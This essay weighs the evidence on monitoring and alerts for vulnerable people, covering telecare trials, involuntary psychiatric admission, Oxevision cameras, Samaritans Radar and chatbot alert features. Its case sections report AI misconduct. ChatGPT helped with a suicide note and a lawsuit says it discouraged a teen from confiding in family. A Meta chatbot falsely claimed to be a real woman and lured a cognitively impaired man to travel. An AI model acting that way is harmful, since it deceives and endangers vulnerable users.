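The Whole System Demonstrator, an earlier English trial, tested telecare for people with social care needs and did not specifically recruit people with dementia. Councils hoped telecare would save money and delay admissions. According to Lariviere and colleagues, it didn't reduce hospital use or admissions to care homes, and it cost more than usual care, but it did slow the decline in people's mental-health-related quality of life over twelve months. Howard and colleagues also cite a combined analysis of two small, short trials in dementia, which found no significant delay in entering care.

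ATTILA recruited people between 2013 and 2016, so it can't show whether today's radar units, or software that learns someone's routine, would do better. A ceiling radar would have solved one of Violet Draper's problems, because she couldn't have left it off, but it wouldn't have improved a council's assessment or brought anyone to her house faster.

Buyers therefore need evidence of more than good detection. The Kuala Lumpur pilot, in up to 50 homes, can show whether the system detects falls and whether residents tolerate it. It is far too small to show whether people stay at home longer, since ATTILA needed about ten times as many participants to test for even a large effect. Researchers could get useful answers sooner by measuring a more direct effect of the device, such as how long people lie on the floor before help arrives.

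### Does a relative's peace of mind count?

Families often say that monitoring gives them peace of mind, as did some of the carers in Lariviere and colleagues' study. But *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being* (Davies, Brini and colleagues, 2020) compared the carers in the two ATTILA groups over the first 24 weeks and found no significant differences in burden, anxiety or depression. It also found none among carers who lived with the person or were married to them, who might have had the most to gain.

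Davies and colleagues suggest that the carers may not have been distressed enough at the start to improve much. Average burden was mild to moderate, and average depression scores were just below the usual cut-off, but anxiety was somewhat above the normal range and had some room to fall. Too many carers dropped out for Davies and colleagues to analyse the later months of the trial. Carers in both groups also had some equipment in the home, and a pendant alarm may provide much of the reassurance by itself.

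Monitoring can also give relatives false reassurance. Lauren Smith lived in another county and followed her father's movements through an app, which showed him getting up and walking about. But the fieldworker hardly ever saw him leave his chair. On one visit they watched the dog jump onto the couch in front of the motion sensor, and Lauren began to wonder how much of the recorded activity had been the dog's. Her false reassurance had made it less likely that anyone would notice how little her father moved.

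An older person may lose something when a monitoring device reassures relatives, even if the reassurance is justified. Mark Clyde used to visit his father, who had dementia, at weekends to check that he had heated up and eaten his meals. Once his father had a fall detector, Mark phoned instead, because he trusted the call centre to tell him about a fall. His father lost the company of those visits, and his meals were no longer checked in person. The detector couldn't show whether he had eaten, and he might not remember correctly when asked.

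A relative's peace of mind is a benefit to the relative, but it benefits the person being monitored only if it changes something in that person's life. A daughter who sleeps through the night may be able to keep caring for her father at home for another year, and a son who trusts a tracker may stop arguing every time his mother puts on her coat. These effects are plausible, but ATTILA found neither less strain among carers nor a significant delay in entering care, so families can't assume they will happen. After a few months, families could check whether the person goes out more or less than before, and whether relatives visit more or less.

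It also matters whether the person cares about the relative's worry. Some parents would gladly wear a tag so their daughter can sleep, and that is a generous reason to consent.

### Safety plans, follow-up and rescues

The evidence for less coercive measures in a suicidal crisis is encouraging. Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care*, studied 1,640 suicidal patients at nine emergency departments for American veterans. At five of these, staff wrote a safety plan with each patient and phoned them after they went home. Over the next six months, 3.03% of these patients showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.29% at the other four, which gave usual care. If the plan and the calls caused the whole difference, they would prevent suicidal behaviour in about one of every 44 patients who received them.

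The study didn't randomly assign hospitals to use the plans, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the result. It also tested the plans together with follow-up phone calls, so it can't show how much each contributed. A chatbot that helps someone write a plan provides only the first part, without a follow-up call.

Older randomised evidence supports follow-up alone. Motto and Bostrom (2001), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention*, followed 843 people who had been in hospital because of depression or a suicidal state and had refused further treatment. Several times a year, half received short, friendly letters that asked nothing of them. Fewer people in that half died by suicide, and the difference was statistically significant for the first two years. Later trials of similar contact have had mixed results, but the letters intruded very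 little, so even a modest benefit would justify them.

A rescue without consent is much harder to evaluate. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (Gould et al., 2016) analysed counsellors' reports on 491 calls to American crisis centres from people the counsellors thought might die soon. Counsellors got the caller to cooperate in staying safe on about three-quarters of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation on about a quarter. But the reports don't cover what happened to the callers in the following months, so they can't show how many lives the rescues saved or how many people never rang again.

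Police welfare checks raise the same difficulty. If officers find someone alive, nobody knows whether that person would have died without the visit. The visit may also lead to a long detention. PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news organisation, describes a man in crisis who was met by several police cars. Officers handcuffed him and took him to hospital, where he was held for nearly two weeks. The article concludes that the process both helped and harmed him.

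### Hospital admissions on which doctors would disagree

Doctors try to admit the people in most danger, so comparing those they admit against their will with those they send home would be misleading. A trial that assigned forced admission at random would be hard to defend. *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* discusses these obstacles and calls for authorities to collect data systematically.

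*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) addresses the problem using cases from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone there arrives at an emergency department for this kind of assessment, the next free doctor usually takes the case. Doctors near the lenient end of the range admitted 64% of the people they assessed, while those near the strict end admitted 93%. Patients get a lenient or strict doctor largely by chance, which can substitute for random assignment in a trial.

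To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose strict doctors admit 900 of 1,000 patients and lenient doctors admit 700 of 1,000 similar patients. The extra 200 are borderline patients whom strict doctors would admit and lenient doctors would send home. If the strict doctors' patients have two more deaths in total, and the doctors affect deaths only through admission, then those two deaths must come from the extra 200 admissions, so admission raised that group's risk of death by one percentage point.

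The real analysis covered 16,630 first-time assessments of adults under 65 between 2014 and 2023, and compared doctors who worked in the same hospital at similar times. About 43% of the patients were judgement calls. Within three months of the assessment, admission had these effects on them:

| Outcome | If sent home | If admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

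For these patients, admission nearly doubled the risks it was meant to prevent. Emanuel and colleagues think disruption to patients' lives may be part of the explanation. Earnings fell by $1,128, about 19%, in the quarter after admission, and more people who hadn't recently used a homeless shelter went to one. Admission also didn't lead to more outpatient treatment afterwards.

Doctors had assessed the people they sent home and normally referred them to voluntary outpatient services. The study therefore compares admission with a milder response, as the necessity step of the proportionality test requires.

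### How far to trust the result

The finding doesn't apply to people whom every doctor would admit. Someone who has just survived a suicide attempt and says they will try again may well be safer in hospital, but this method can't measure whether they are. *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*, a commentary by the psychiatrist Awais Aftab, has too broad a title for a result about borderline cases.

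Allegheny County is also unusual. Its doctors admitted 78% of the people they assessed, possibly in part because of a fatal shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012. Where doctors admit fewer people, the patients they are unsure about would probably be more ill, and admission might help them. Deaths were rare, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The figures also combine suicides with overdoses, many of which may have been accidents.

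The writer Freddie deBoer thinks the study has more fundamental problems. In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, he points out that 48% of the admitted patients had a serious mental illness, compared with 29% of those sent home, so the admitted patients might have done worse anyway. This would be a decisive objection if the study had simply compared the two groups, but Emanuel and colleagues compared patients by which doctor they happened to get. They found that patients' recorded characteristics didn't predict whether they saw a strict or a lenient doctor.

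deBoer is on firmer ground when he doubts that doctors affect patients only through the decision to admit. A lenient doctor may also be better at calming people down or finding them help outside hospital. Part of the apparent harm of admission would then really be the benefit of seeing a better doctor. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption directly. They do note that a different team treats patients once they are admitted, which removes one way in which the first doctor could matter, but the conversation in the emergency department remains.

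Each patient saw only one doctor, although he also describes the judgement calls as patients on whom two doctors had disagreed. The researchers inferred the size and typical features of this borderline group from differences between doctors, so nobody can say which patients belonged to it. A provider therefore can't use the study to identify the people whom admission would harm.

Emanuel and colleagues tested whether being taken to hospital for assessment is itself harmful. This is the closest their study comes to measuring the effect of a police visit, since police bring in most of these people. When a relative requests an assessment, an official decides whether to approve it, and some officials approve far more requests than others. The study used this difference to estimate the effect of assessment and found no significant effect on deaths or violent charges, but the estimate was too imprecise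 to rule out a considerable benefit or harm.

For a monitoring assistant, the study is mainly a warning about what may follow an alert. If a company sends police to a user on ambiguous evidence, a doctor may then see that user as a borderline case. Emanuel and colleagues' result suggests that for some of these people, the net benefit of sending police (B in the rule for setting thresholds) could be negative if the visit leads to a forced admission. The man who says he will act within the hour and then stops replying is a different case, because doctors might agree about him.

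The county has meanwhile approved another form of compulsion, assisted outpatient treatment. PublicSource's *Allegheny County greenlights assisted outpatient treatment* reports that officials were responding to calls for an option "at a lower threshold of risk" than the law requires for forced admission, and that they judged doing nothing to be riskier than trying it. Treatment outside hospital would disrupt people's jobs and housing less, so the results for forced admission don't show that it will fail. Those results are still a good reason to measure what happens to the people who receive it.

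### Alerts to friends and parents

The evidence that chatbot alerts help people is still mostly indirect. OpenAI's announcement and help pages for Trusted Contact explain how an alert reaches a friend, but not whether users were safer afterwards. The Youth AI Safety Institute used invented conversations to test whether parents received alerts, so its results can't show how alerts affect real teenagers. The survey of people who turned to AI in a crisis recorded what they did after talking to a chatbot, with no alert involved.

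The evidence on follow-up gives some reason to hope that alerts help, because an alert also leads to contact from someone who cares. But the veterans had already met hospital staff and made a plan with them, and the letters in Motto and Bostrom's trial made no demands. A friend who gets a message from OpenAI has no training, may panic, and may call the police, so the follow-up results can't be assumed to apply to these alerts.

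OpenAI could partly test whether these alerts protect people by inviting a random selection of new users to name a contact, while leaving the feature open to everyone. This wouldn't withhold an alert from anyone, but the trial would have to be enormous. Suppose that one user in 1,000 attempts suicide in a year, that the invitation leads an extra 10% of users to name a contact, and that having a contact prevents a fifth of their attempts. The invitation would then reduce attempts by 2% overall, and OpenAI would need about 39 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It has enough users, but it doesn't know which of them attempt suicide, and linking chat accounts to medical records on that scale would itself be a serious intrusion.

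A smaller study could compare two versions of the alert among users and their chosen contacts who have agreed to take part. One version might ask the contact to check in, and the other might also include what the user had said beforehand would help. A few days later, researchers could ask both people whether they had talked, whether anyone had called the police, and whether the user would want the same thing to happen again. The answers would show whether an alert usually leads to a conversation or a call to the police, but they wouldn't measure how many lives alerts save, and they would leave out users who had died or cut off contact.

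## Documented overreach and documented neglect

Nobody has yet measured how chatbot alerts affect the people they concern, so most knowledge of how monitoring goes wrong comes from individual cases that reached the press, a public inquiry or a court. A single case can show what a system had picked up, what happened next, and what else someone could have done, but not how common the failure is.

The proportionality test applies directly to overreach, because there is an interference to examine. To apply it to neglect, a critic has to name a step that was available at the time and would have passed all four of the test's questions, which is much easier to do after a death than before it.

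### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014 Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched a free tool for Twitter called Radar. Anyone could sign up to have Radar scan the tweets of the people they followed. According to Samaritans, the tool looked for keywords and phrases suggesting that someone was struggling to cope, then emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet with advice on offering support. The people who wrote the tweets didn't know who was using Radar on them, and nobody asked for their consent. The charity suspended the tool after nine days of criticism and closed it for good in March 2015.

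Responsible Data's *Reflection Stories 2, Communication* quotes the communications director of Samaritans, who defended Radar by saying that only the subscriber saw an alert, and the subscriber could see the tweet anyway. Samaritans itself didn't monitor the tweets. On this view, Radar only gave people a second chance to notice a friend's call for help.

An alert changes what a public tweet reveals. A gloomy remark at two in the morning would normally drop out of sight within hours, but Samaritans Radar turned it into an email suggesting that its author was in trouble. Responsible Data also points out that people with few followers often think of their tweets as private, even though anyone can read them. An abusive former partner who followed the author could have signed up as easily as a worried sister, and would have learned when the author was most vulnerable.

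When Radar sent an alert, it had only a matching phrase and a subscriber's address. It had no information about whether the phrase was a joke or how the subscriber got on with the person who wrote it. People who objected could join a "whitelist" by sending the charity a direct message, according to ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash*. This didn't help people who hadn't heard of Radar, and anyone who wanted to opt out had to contact a suicide charity.

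Radar had a legitimate aim and might have helped some people, though nine days was too short to find out. It failed the necessity test because Samaritans could have let people switch on scanning for their own tweets and choose who would get the alerts, which is roughly how OpenAI's Trusted Contact works. Fewer people would have signed up, and some of those left out might have needed help. But if a tool frightens people into silence, their friends have fewer warning signs to notice. TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* argues that Radar distressed the people it was meant to help.

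The charity apologised. When it closed Radar, its chief executive cited the concerns about privacy and data protection and said the charity had deleted the data, Civil Society reported.

### Oxevision on mental health wards

Oxevision is a camera system for the bedrooms of psychiatric inpatients in England. Its infrared cameras estimate a patient's pulse from tiny colour changes in the skin, according to the BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*. The manufacturer, formerly Oxehealth and now LIO Health, said that half of England's NHS mental health trusts (public bodies that each run health services in an area) used it. *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech* (Williamson, 2026) reports that the system films around the clock and that staff can watch live, identifiable video on handheld and wall screens.

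There is a decent argument for such a system. Staff have to check on at-risk patients throughout the night, and one trust, Oxford Health, noted that these checks can disturb sleep and damage the relationship between patients and staff. If a nurse can confirm from the corridor that a patient is breathing, the patient may sleep better.

The main dispute is over consent. The Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into the deaths of mental health inpatients in Essex, asked other trusts how they used the cameras. The Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026) shows how much four of them differed:

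| Trust | Where it used the cameras | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| North East London | Bedrooms, seclusion rooms and places of safety; since withdrawn from most wards | Not required at first; later opt-in for bedrooms, but on by default in the other rooms |
| Oxford Health | 25 of its 26 mental health wards | Opt-in, but staff can override a patient who lacks capacity if they think it is in the patient's interest |
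| East London | Seclusion areas only | No standard process; patients can't opt out unless clinicians agree |
| South London and Maudsley | One seclusion room and a unit for a single patient, until 2022 | Not sought |

Staff use a seclusion room to isolate a patient whose behaviour they consider dangerous. A place of safety is where police take someone in a mental health crisis for assessment.

The North East London trust's first rules required staff to tell patients about the cameras but not to get their consent. Staff would respect an objection only "if clinically safe to do so". By October 2023 the bedroom cameras were off unless a patient agreed or staff identified a need. In July 2025, while the trust was considering a new four-year contract, an internal review found insufficient evidence that the system achieved its intended results and little evidence that patients' consent had been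 informed, voluntary and free from coercion.

So an opt-in rule hadn't solved the problem. This isn't surprising, because inpatients depend on the staff who ask for their consent. Someone who hopes to go home next week may agree to a camera to seem cooperative.

The July review recommended ending the use of Oxevision in bedrooms and phasing it out elsewhere, but in January 2026 a further paper recommended keeping it in seclusion rooms and places of safety. That distinction makes sense because a secluded patient may be acutely ill, and staff may be unable to go in safely to check their breathing. Most patients asleep in their own bedrooms are in much less immediate danger, and they may be on the ward for weeks. The same camera could therefore be proportionate in a seclusion room but not in a bedroom.

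The trust's review suggests that Oxevision failed the suitability test in bedrooms. Even with better evidence of benefit, using it on every patient by default would also fail the necessity test, because staff could leave the camera off until a particular patient needed it.

South London and Maudsley's unit for a single patient is harder to judge. The trust kept a woman with complex needs apart from other patients, and had an Oxevision system in every area of her unit for about three years. Staff decided on this under the rules for people who lack capacity, in what they took to be her best interests. The system let them check her vital signs with less risk to themselves. Protecting nurses is a legitimate aim, but a reviewer would need to weigh it separately from protecting her. The trust says it found no problems with its use of the cameras.

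The cameras worked against their own purpose for some patients. *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?* reports that some were so frightened of being watched that they slept in a bathroom or a corridor. A patient who does that sleeps less than one whom a nurse checks every hour, and is no longer in the camera's view.

### The NHS guidance and the inquiry so far

NHS England, which oversees the trusts, wrote to mental health providers about these systems in September 2023 and commissioned a rapid review of the evidence. It later published principles for using digital technology on wards, asking trusts to check the law, record why they chose a technology, assess its impact and involve patients in buying and introducing it. NSUN, a network of people with experience of mental distress, calls the recommendations vague and light-touch. They do leave a lot to each trust, so differences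 like those in the table may well continue.

LIO Health's head of patient safety accepted at the Lampard Inquiry that round-the-clock filming could seriously invade a patient's privacy, according to Novara Media's *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (2026). The company maintains that its system, Oxevision, has played a critical role in preventing harm. Bereaved families and former patients have asked the inquiry to recommend that the NHS stop using Oxevision while the inquiry continues. The Lampard Inquiry's *21 July 2026 Transcript* (2026) shows that trusts were still giving evidence that month, so the material on Oxevision so far consists of testimony and documents rather than findings.

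### A camera with its alert on mute

The inquiry has also heard that Oxevision may have contributed to neglect. Patient Safety Learning summarises campaigners' concern that staff relied on it too much. Williamson reports that the technology "has been linked to at least four inpatient deaths", but such a link doesn't establish that the cameras caused any of the deaths or could have prevented them.

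The BBC describes the inquest into the death of a 16-year-old girl in the care of the Essex trust. A member of staff should have been with her at all times. The inquest heard that the Oxevision alert for her bedroom was muted and that she was alone for 28 minutes. It also heard that the trust had since changed the alert system.

The further step in her case needed no technology, since her care already called for a person beside her. Those facts don't show whether an audible alert would have brought someone in time. But for those 28 minutes, the camera in her bedroom fully intruded on her privacy while providing almost none of the protection meant to justify it.

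Trusts had recognised the risk of relying on the cameras. North East London's procedure described Oxevision as a "safety net" between staff checks, and East London lists the danger that staff will use it instead of seeing the patient. Written procedures may have little effect on a short-staffed night, when a normal pulse on the screen makes it tempting to put off the next check.

### Sophie Rottenberg

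Sophie Rottenberg, an American health policy analyst, killed herself in February 2025, at 29, after several months of anxiety, poor sleep and depression. In July her parents discovered that she had been confiding in ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described the conversations in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025). Reiley later shared the log of nearly 1,800 pages with NPR for *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

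In early November Rottenberg told ChatGPT that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving, but that she really didn't want to because of what it would do to her family. ChatGPT urged her to reach out to someone at once. She also said that she hadn't told anybody about her suicidal thoughts, didn't plan to, and wasn't being truthful with her therapist. At various times ChatGPT recommended professional help, a safety plan and the 988 crisis line.

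Accounts of the conversations differ on two points. Scripps News (2025) reports that Reiley's daughter began by telling ChatGPT to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals, and that it seems to have complied. But the log NPR quotes contains several referrals. NPR also reports that ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note but wrote one the third time she asked, whereas Reiley's essay says that her daughter asked it to improve her note. On either account, ChatGPT helped with a suicide note when it should have refused.

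She eventually told her parents in December that she was suicidal, but she presented the crisis as passing and told them not to worry. They still did not know that she had made a plan or how much she was hiding.

By November, Rottenberg had described a plan with an approximate date, which is much stronger grounds for an alert than low mood. But she was an adult who had given her own reason for staying alive, and the date was weeks away, which left time for steps that didn't override her. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first and asked Rottenberg why it was so hard to tell her therapist about them. Whiteside thinks ChatGPT missed a chance to help Rottenberg find the words. It could, for example, have offered to draft two sentences for her to read at her next appointment.

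That would have easily passed all four questions, so the neglect is clearest there. Reiley adds that the chatbot never assessed how likely her daughter was to act. By the time Rottenberg asked for a note, there was a good case for having a trained person read the conversation at once and, if they thought the danger was immediate, alert someone without her consent.

OpenAI had no contact to alert because it didn't introduce Trusted Contact until May 2026. Even if she had been able to name her mother as her contact, the message would have said only that suicide had come up in a worrying way. She had already told her parents that much in December. A message in January might have shown them that the danger hadn't passed, but she might also have reassured them again.

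Reiley suspects that her daughter hid her worst thoughts from her therapist for fear of going to hospital, and that a chatbot felt safer because talking to it had fewer consequences. If so, Rottenberg would probably have told ChatGPT less if she had expected it to alert someone. But Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of Rottenberg's distress would have reached her friends, parents or therapist. She was less certain in 2025, when she told Scripps News that the family can't know this.

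An AI assistant that keeps everything private can make a user feel less pressure to tell a person, but if it reports users, they may not tell it anything worth reporting. The assistant can avoid most of this conflict by helping a user tell her own therapist, because she stays in control of what she discloses.

Rottenberg's parents decided not to sue.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but didn't end them, because the company put continued use ahead of his safety. The complaint also says that OpenAI blocks users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg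 Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* says that self-harm flags on a user's account rose tenfold and that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family. The centre advised the family's legal team, so this is one side's version of events.

OpenAI replied to the complaint in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and people he trusted. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the company also claimed he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and had told the chatbot that people he asked for help ignored him. The family's lawyer called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to find fault with everyone else, including Adam. In *Our approach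 to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. The company filed the transcripts under seal, but the family later chose to keep only part of them secret.

OpenAI's best evidence that it tried to help also supports the case for doing more. If ChatGPT referred him to help over 100 times, it was repeatedly responding to signs of a danger that the referrals weren't resolving. A trained person should have read the conversations and considered involving an adult long before the hundredth referral.

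An alert to a parent would probably have been justified on either side's account, provided there was no sign that he was unsafe at home. He was 16, and the danger was serious and persistent. OpenAI had no way to send one then, but it introduced alerts to parents about a month after the lawsuit, so the technical obstacles can't have been very great. If people had ignored him, as he wrote while in distress, a message from a company might have been harder to overlook than a hint from a teenager. But he may have been wrong about what other people had noticed.

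If the boy had expected an alert, he might have written less or opened another account. That is a real drawback, but it has to be weighed against what his openness achieved. The public accounts from both sides say he told a chatbot about his suicidal thoughts many times, and neither describes OpenAI telling any adult.

No court has ruled on who is right. In January 2026 a judge ordered *Raine* coordinated with about a dozen similar lawsuits, so that one judge can handle their shared questions before trial. By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. If it is a product, the families can argue that its design was defective without proving carelessness.

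The Lebanese case concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when the boy wrote about suicide. OpenAI already offered alerts to parents, but they work only if a parent has linked an account, and the father says his family had never worried about the technology.

### Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, had been cognitively impaired since a stroke almost a decade earlier and had recently got lost on a walk. The Independent's *Cognitively impaired man traveled to NYC to meet Facebook chatbot* describes how he alarmed his wife in March 2025 by packing for a trip to New York. He was going to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta ran on Facebook Messenger. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reports that during romantic chats, Billie repeatedly assured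 him that it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. He fell while hurrying to catch a train in the dark, and died three days later.

Reuters reviewed the messages, so there is little doubt about what the chatbot wrote. Meta declined to comment on the man's death. The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry in a monitor that classifies incidents from news stories, states that the chatbot's behaviour led directly to his death. The chatbot's invitation explains why he was on his way to a station at night, but the fall was an accident that could have happened on another journey.

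There is no public evidence that Meta's software had noticed the retiree's impairment, but a rule that a chatbot must never claim to be human or invite a user to meet it would have protected him without any inference about his mind. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, found that Meta's guidelines instead allowed its bots to claim they were real. This makes it the clearest case of neglect here. The rule would not have reduced users' privacy, and they would have lost only the false belief that the chatbot was a real person.

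An alert to his family would have been much harder to justify. It would have revealed a married man's romantic messages because of a guess about his capacity, when plenty of competent adults enjoy flirting with a fictional character. It would also have added little, since his wife already knew he was leaving. The family tracked him with an AirTag, a small location tag, but knowing where he was couldn't keep him from falling. According to an extract from the Reuters story in FlowingData (2025), the tag showed him travelling about two miles, stopping near a car park, and then outside a hospital emergency room.

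The worry that people will disclose less if they expect others to be told hardly applies to him. He might have written less to the chatbot if he had expected his wife to hear about it, but he wasn't disclosing a danger, because he thought he was arranging to visit a woman.

### How one system can commit both faults

Monitoring burdens people as soon as it starts, but it protects them only if somebody responds well. A system can intrude on everyone and still fail the person who needs help, as Oxevision did when its alert was muted. Similarly, the care-home resident wore a tracking bracelet, but the system couldn't have found him if he had got outside.

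OpenAI is accused of both neglect and overreach. Families are suing it for doing too little. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of private conversations without consent. The allegation is unproven, but it is compatible with the families' claims. A company can have many conversations reviewed, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety, and still not act on the few that show danger. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff had read the account, but the company told nobody outside it.

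Some of this is unavoidable, because any threshold trades false alarms against missed cases. But several of these failures involved no such trade-off. A hospital could switch off cameras in the bedrooms of patients who don't need them and make sure a nurse stays with the patient who does. Both changes would be improvements, although the nurse costs money.

Overreach can also cause neglect, because staff may mute an alarm that goes off too often, and users who fear a police visit may stop mentioning real danger.

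### Why deaths are easier to see than needless interventions

A death produces records because there may be an inquest, relatives look for an explanation, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents. A needless police visit usually leads to none of this, and the person visited may not want anyone to know it happened. People who become more guarded after an alert leave no record. People whose tweets triggered Radar's emails might never have found out that the emails were sent.

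As an invented example, suppose that in one year 20 people die after a system misses a clear warning, and 2,000 people go through a needless police visit or hospital stay. If the press reports half of the deaths but only one in 500 of the needless interventions, the public hears of ten deaths and four interventions. Neglect then looks two and a half times as common as overreach, although overreach is 100 times as common. This doesn't show that overreach does more harm overall, because a death is far worse than most mistaken visits. But someone who sets a threshold from news reports will misjudge how often each error happens.

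Organisations that collect incidents inherit this bias. Wongbandue died on 28 March 2025. *Incident 1180* (2025), an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates from 20 August. That was six days after Reuters published its investigation, and the entry might not exist without that reporting.

Patients' deaths led to the official scrutiny of Oxevision. The *Terms of reference for the Lampard Inquiry* direct it to investigate how inpatients in Essex died, and allow it to consider serious harm short of death. A patient who lay awake for a month because of the camera and then went home is at the edge of its remit. Her experience is on record mainly because current and former inpatients formed a campaign group, Stop Oxevision, which gave evidence to the inquiry in May 2025.

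Radar is the exception because the people it harmed were already on a public platform where they could complain together, and the charity heard from them within days. Users of a private chatbot don't know who else has had a mistaken alert.

Neglect can stay hidden as well. Rottenberg's parents searched her journals and voice memos for months before her best friend thought to check the chat log. Other families may never look, or may be unable to unlock the device. When an alert prevents a death, there is usually no inquest or lawsuit to make it public, and the person who survived may prefer to keep it private.
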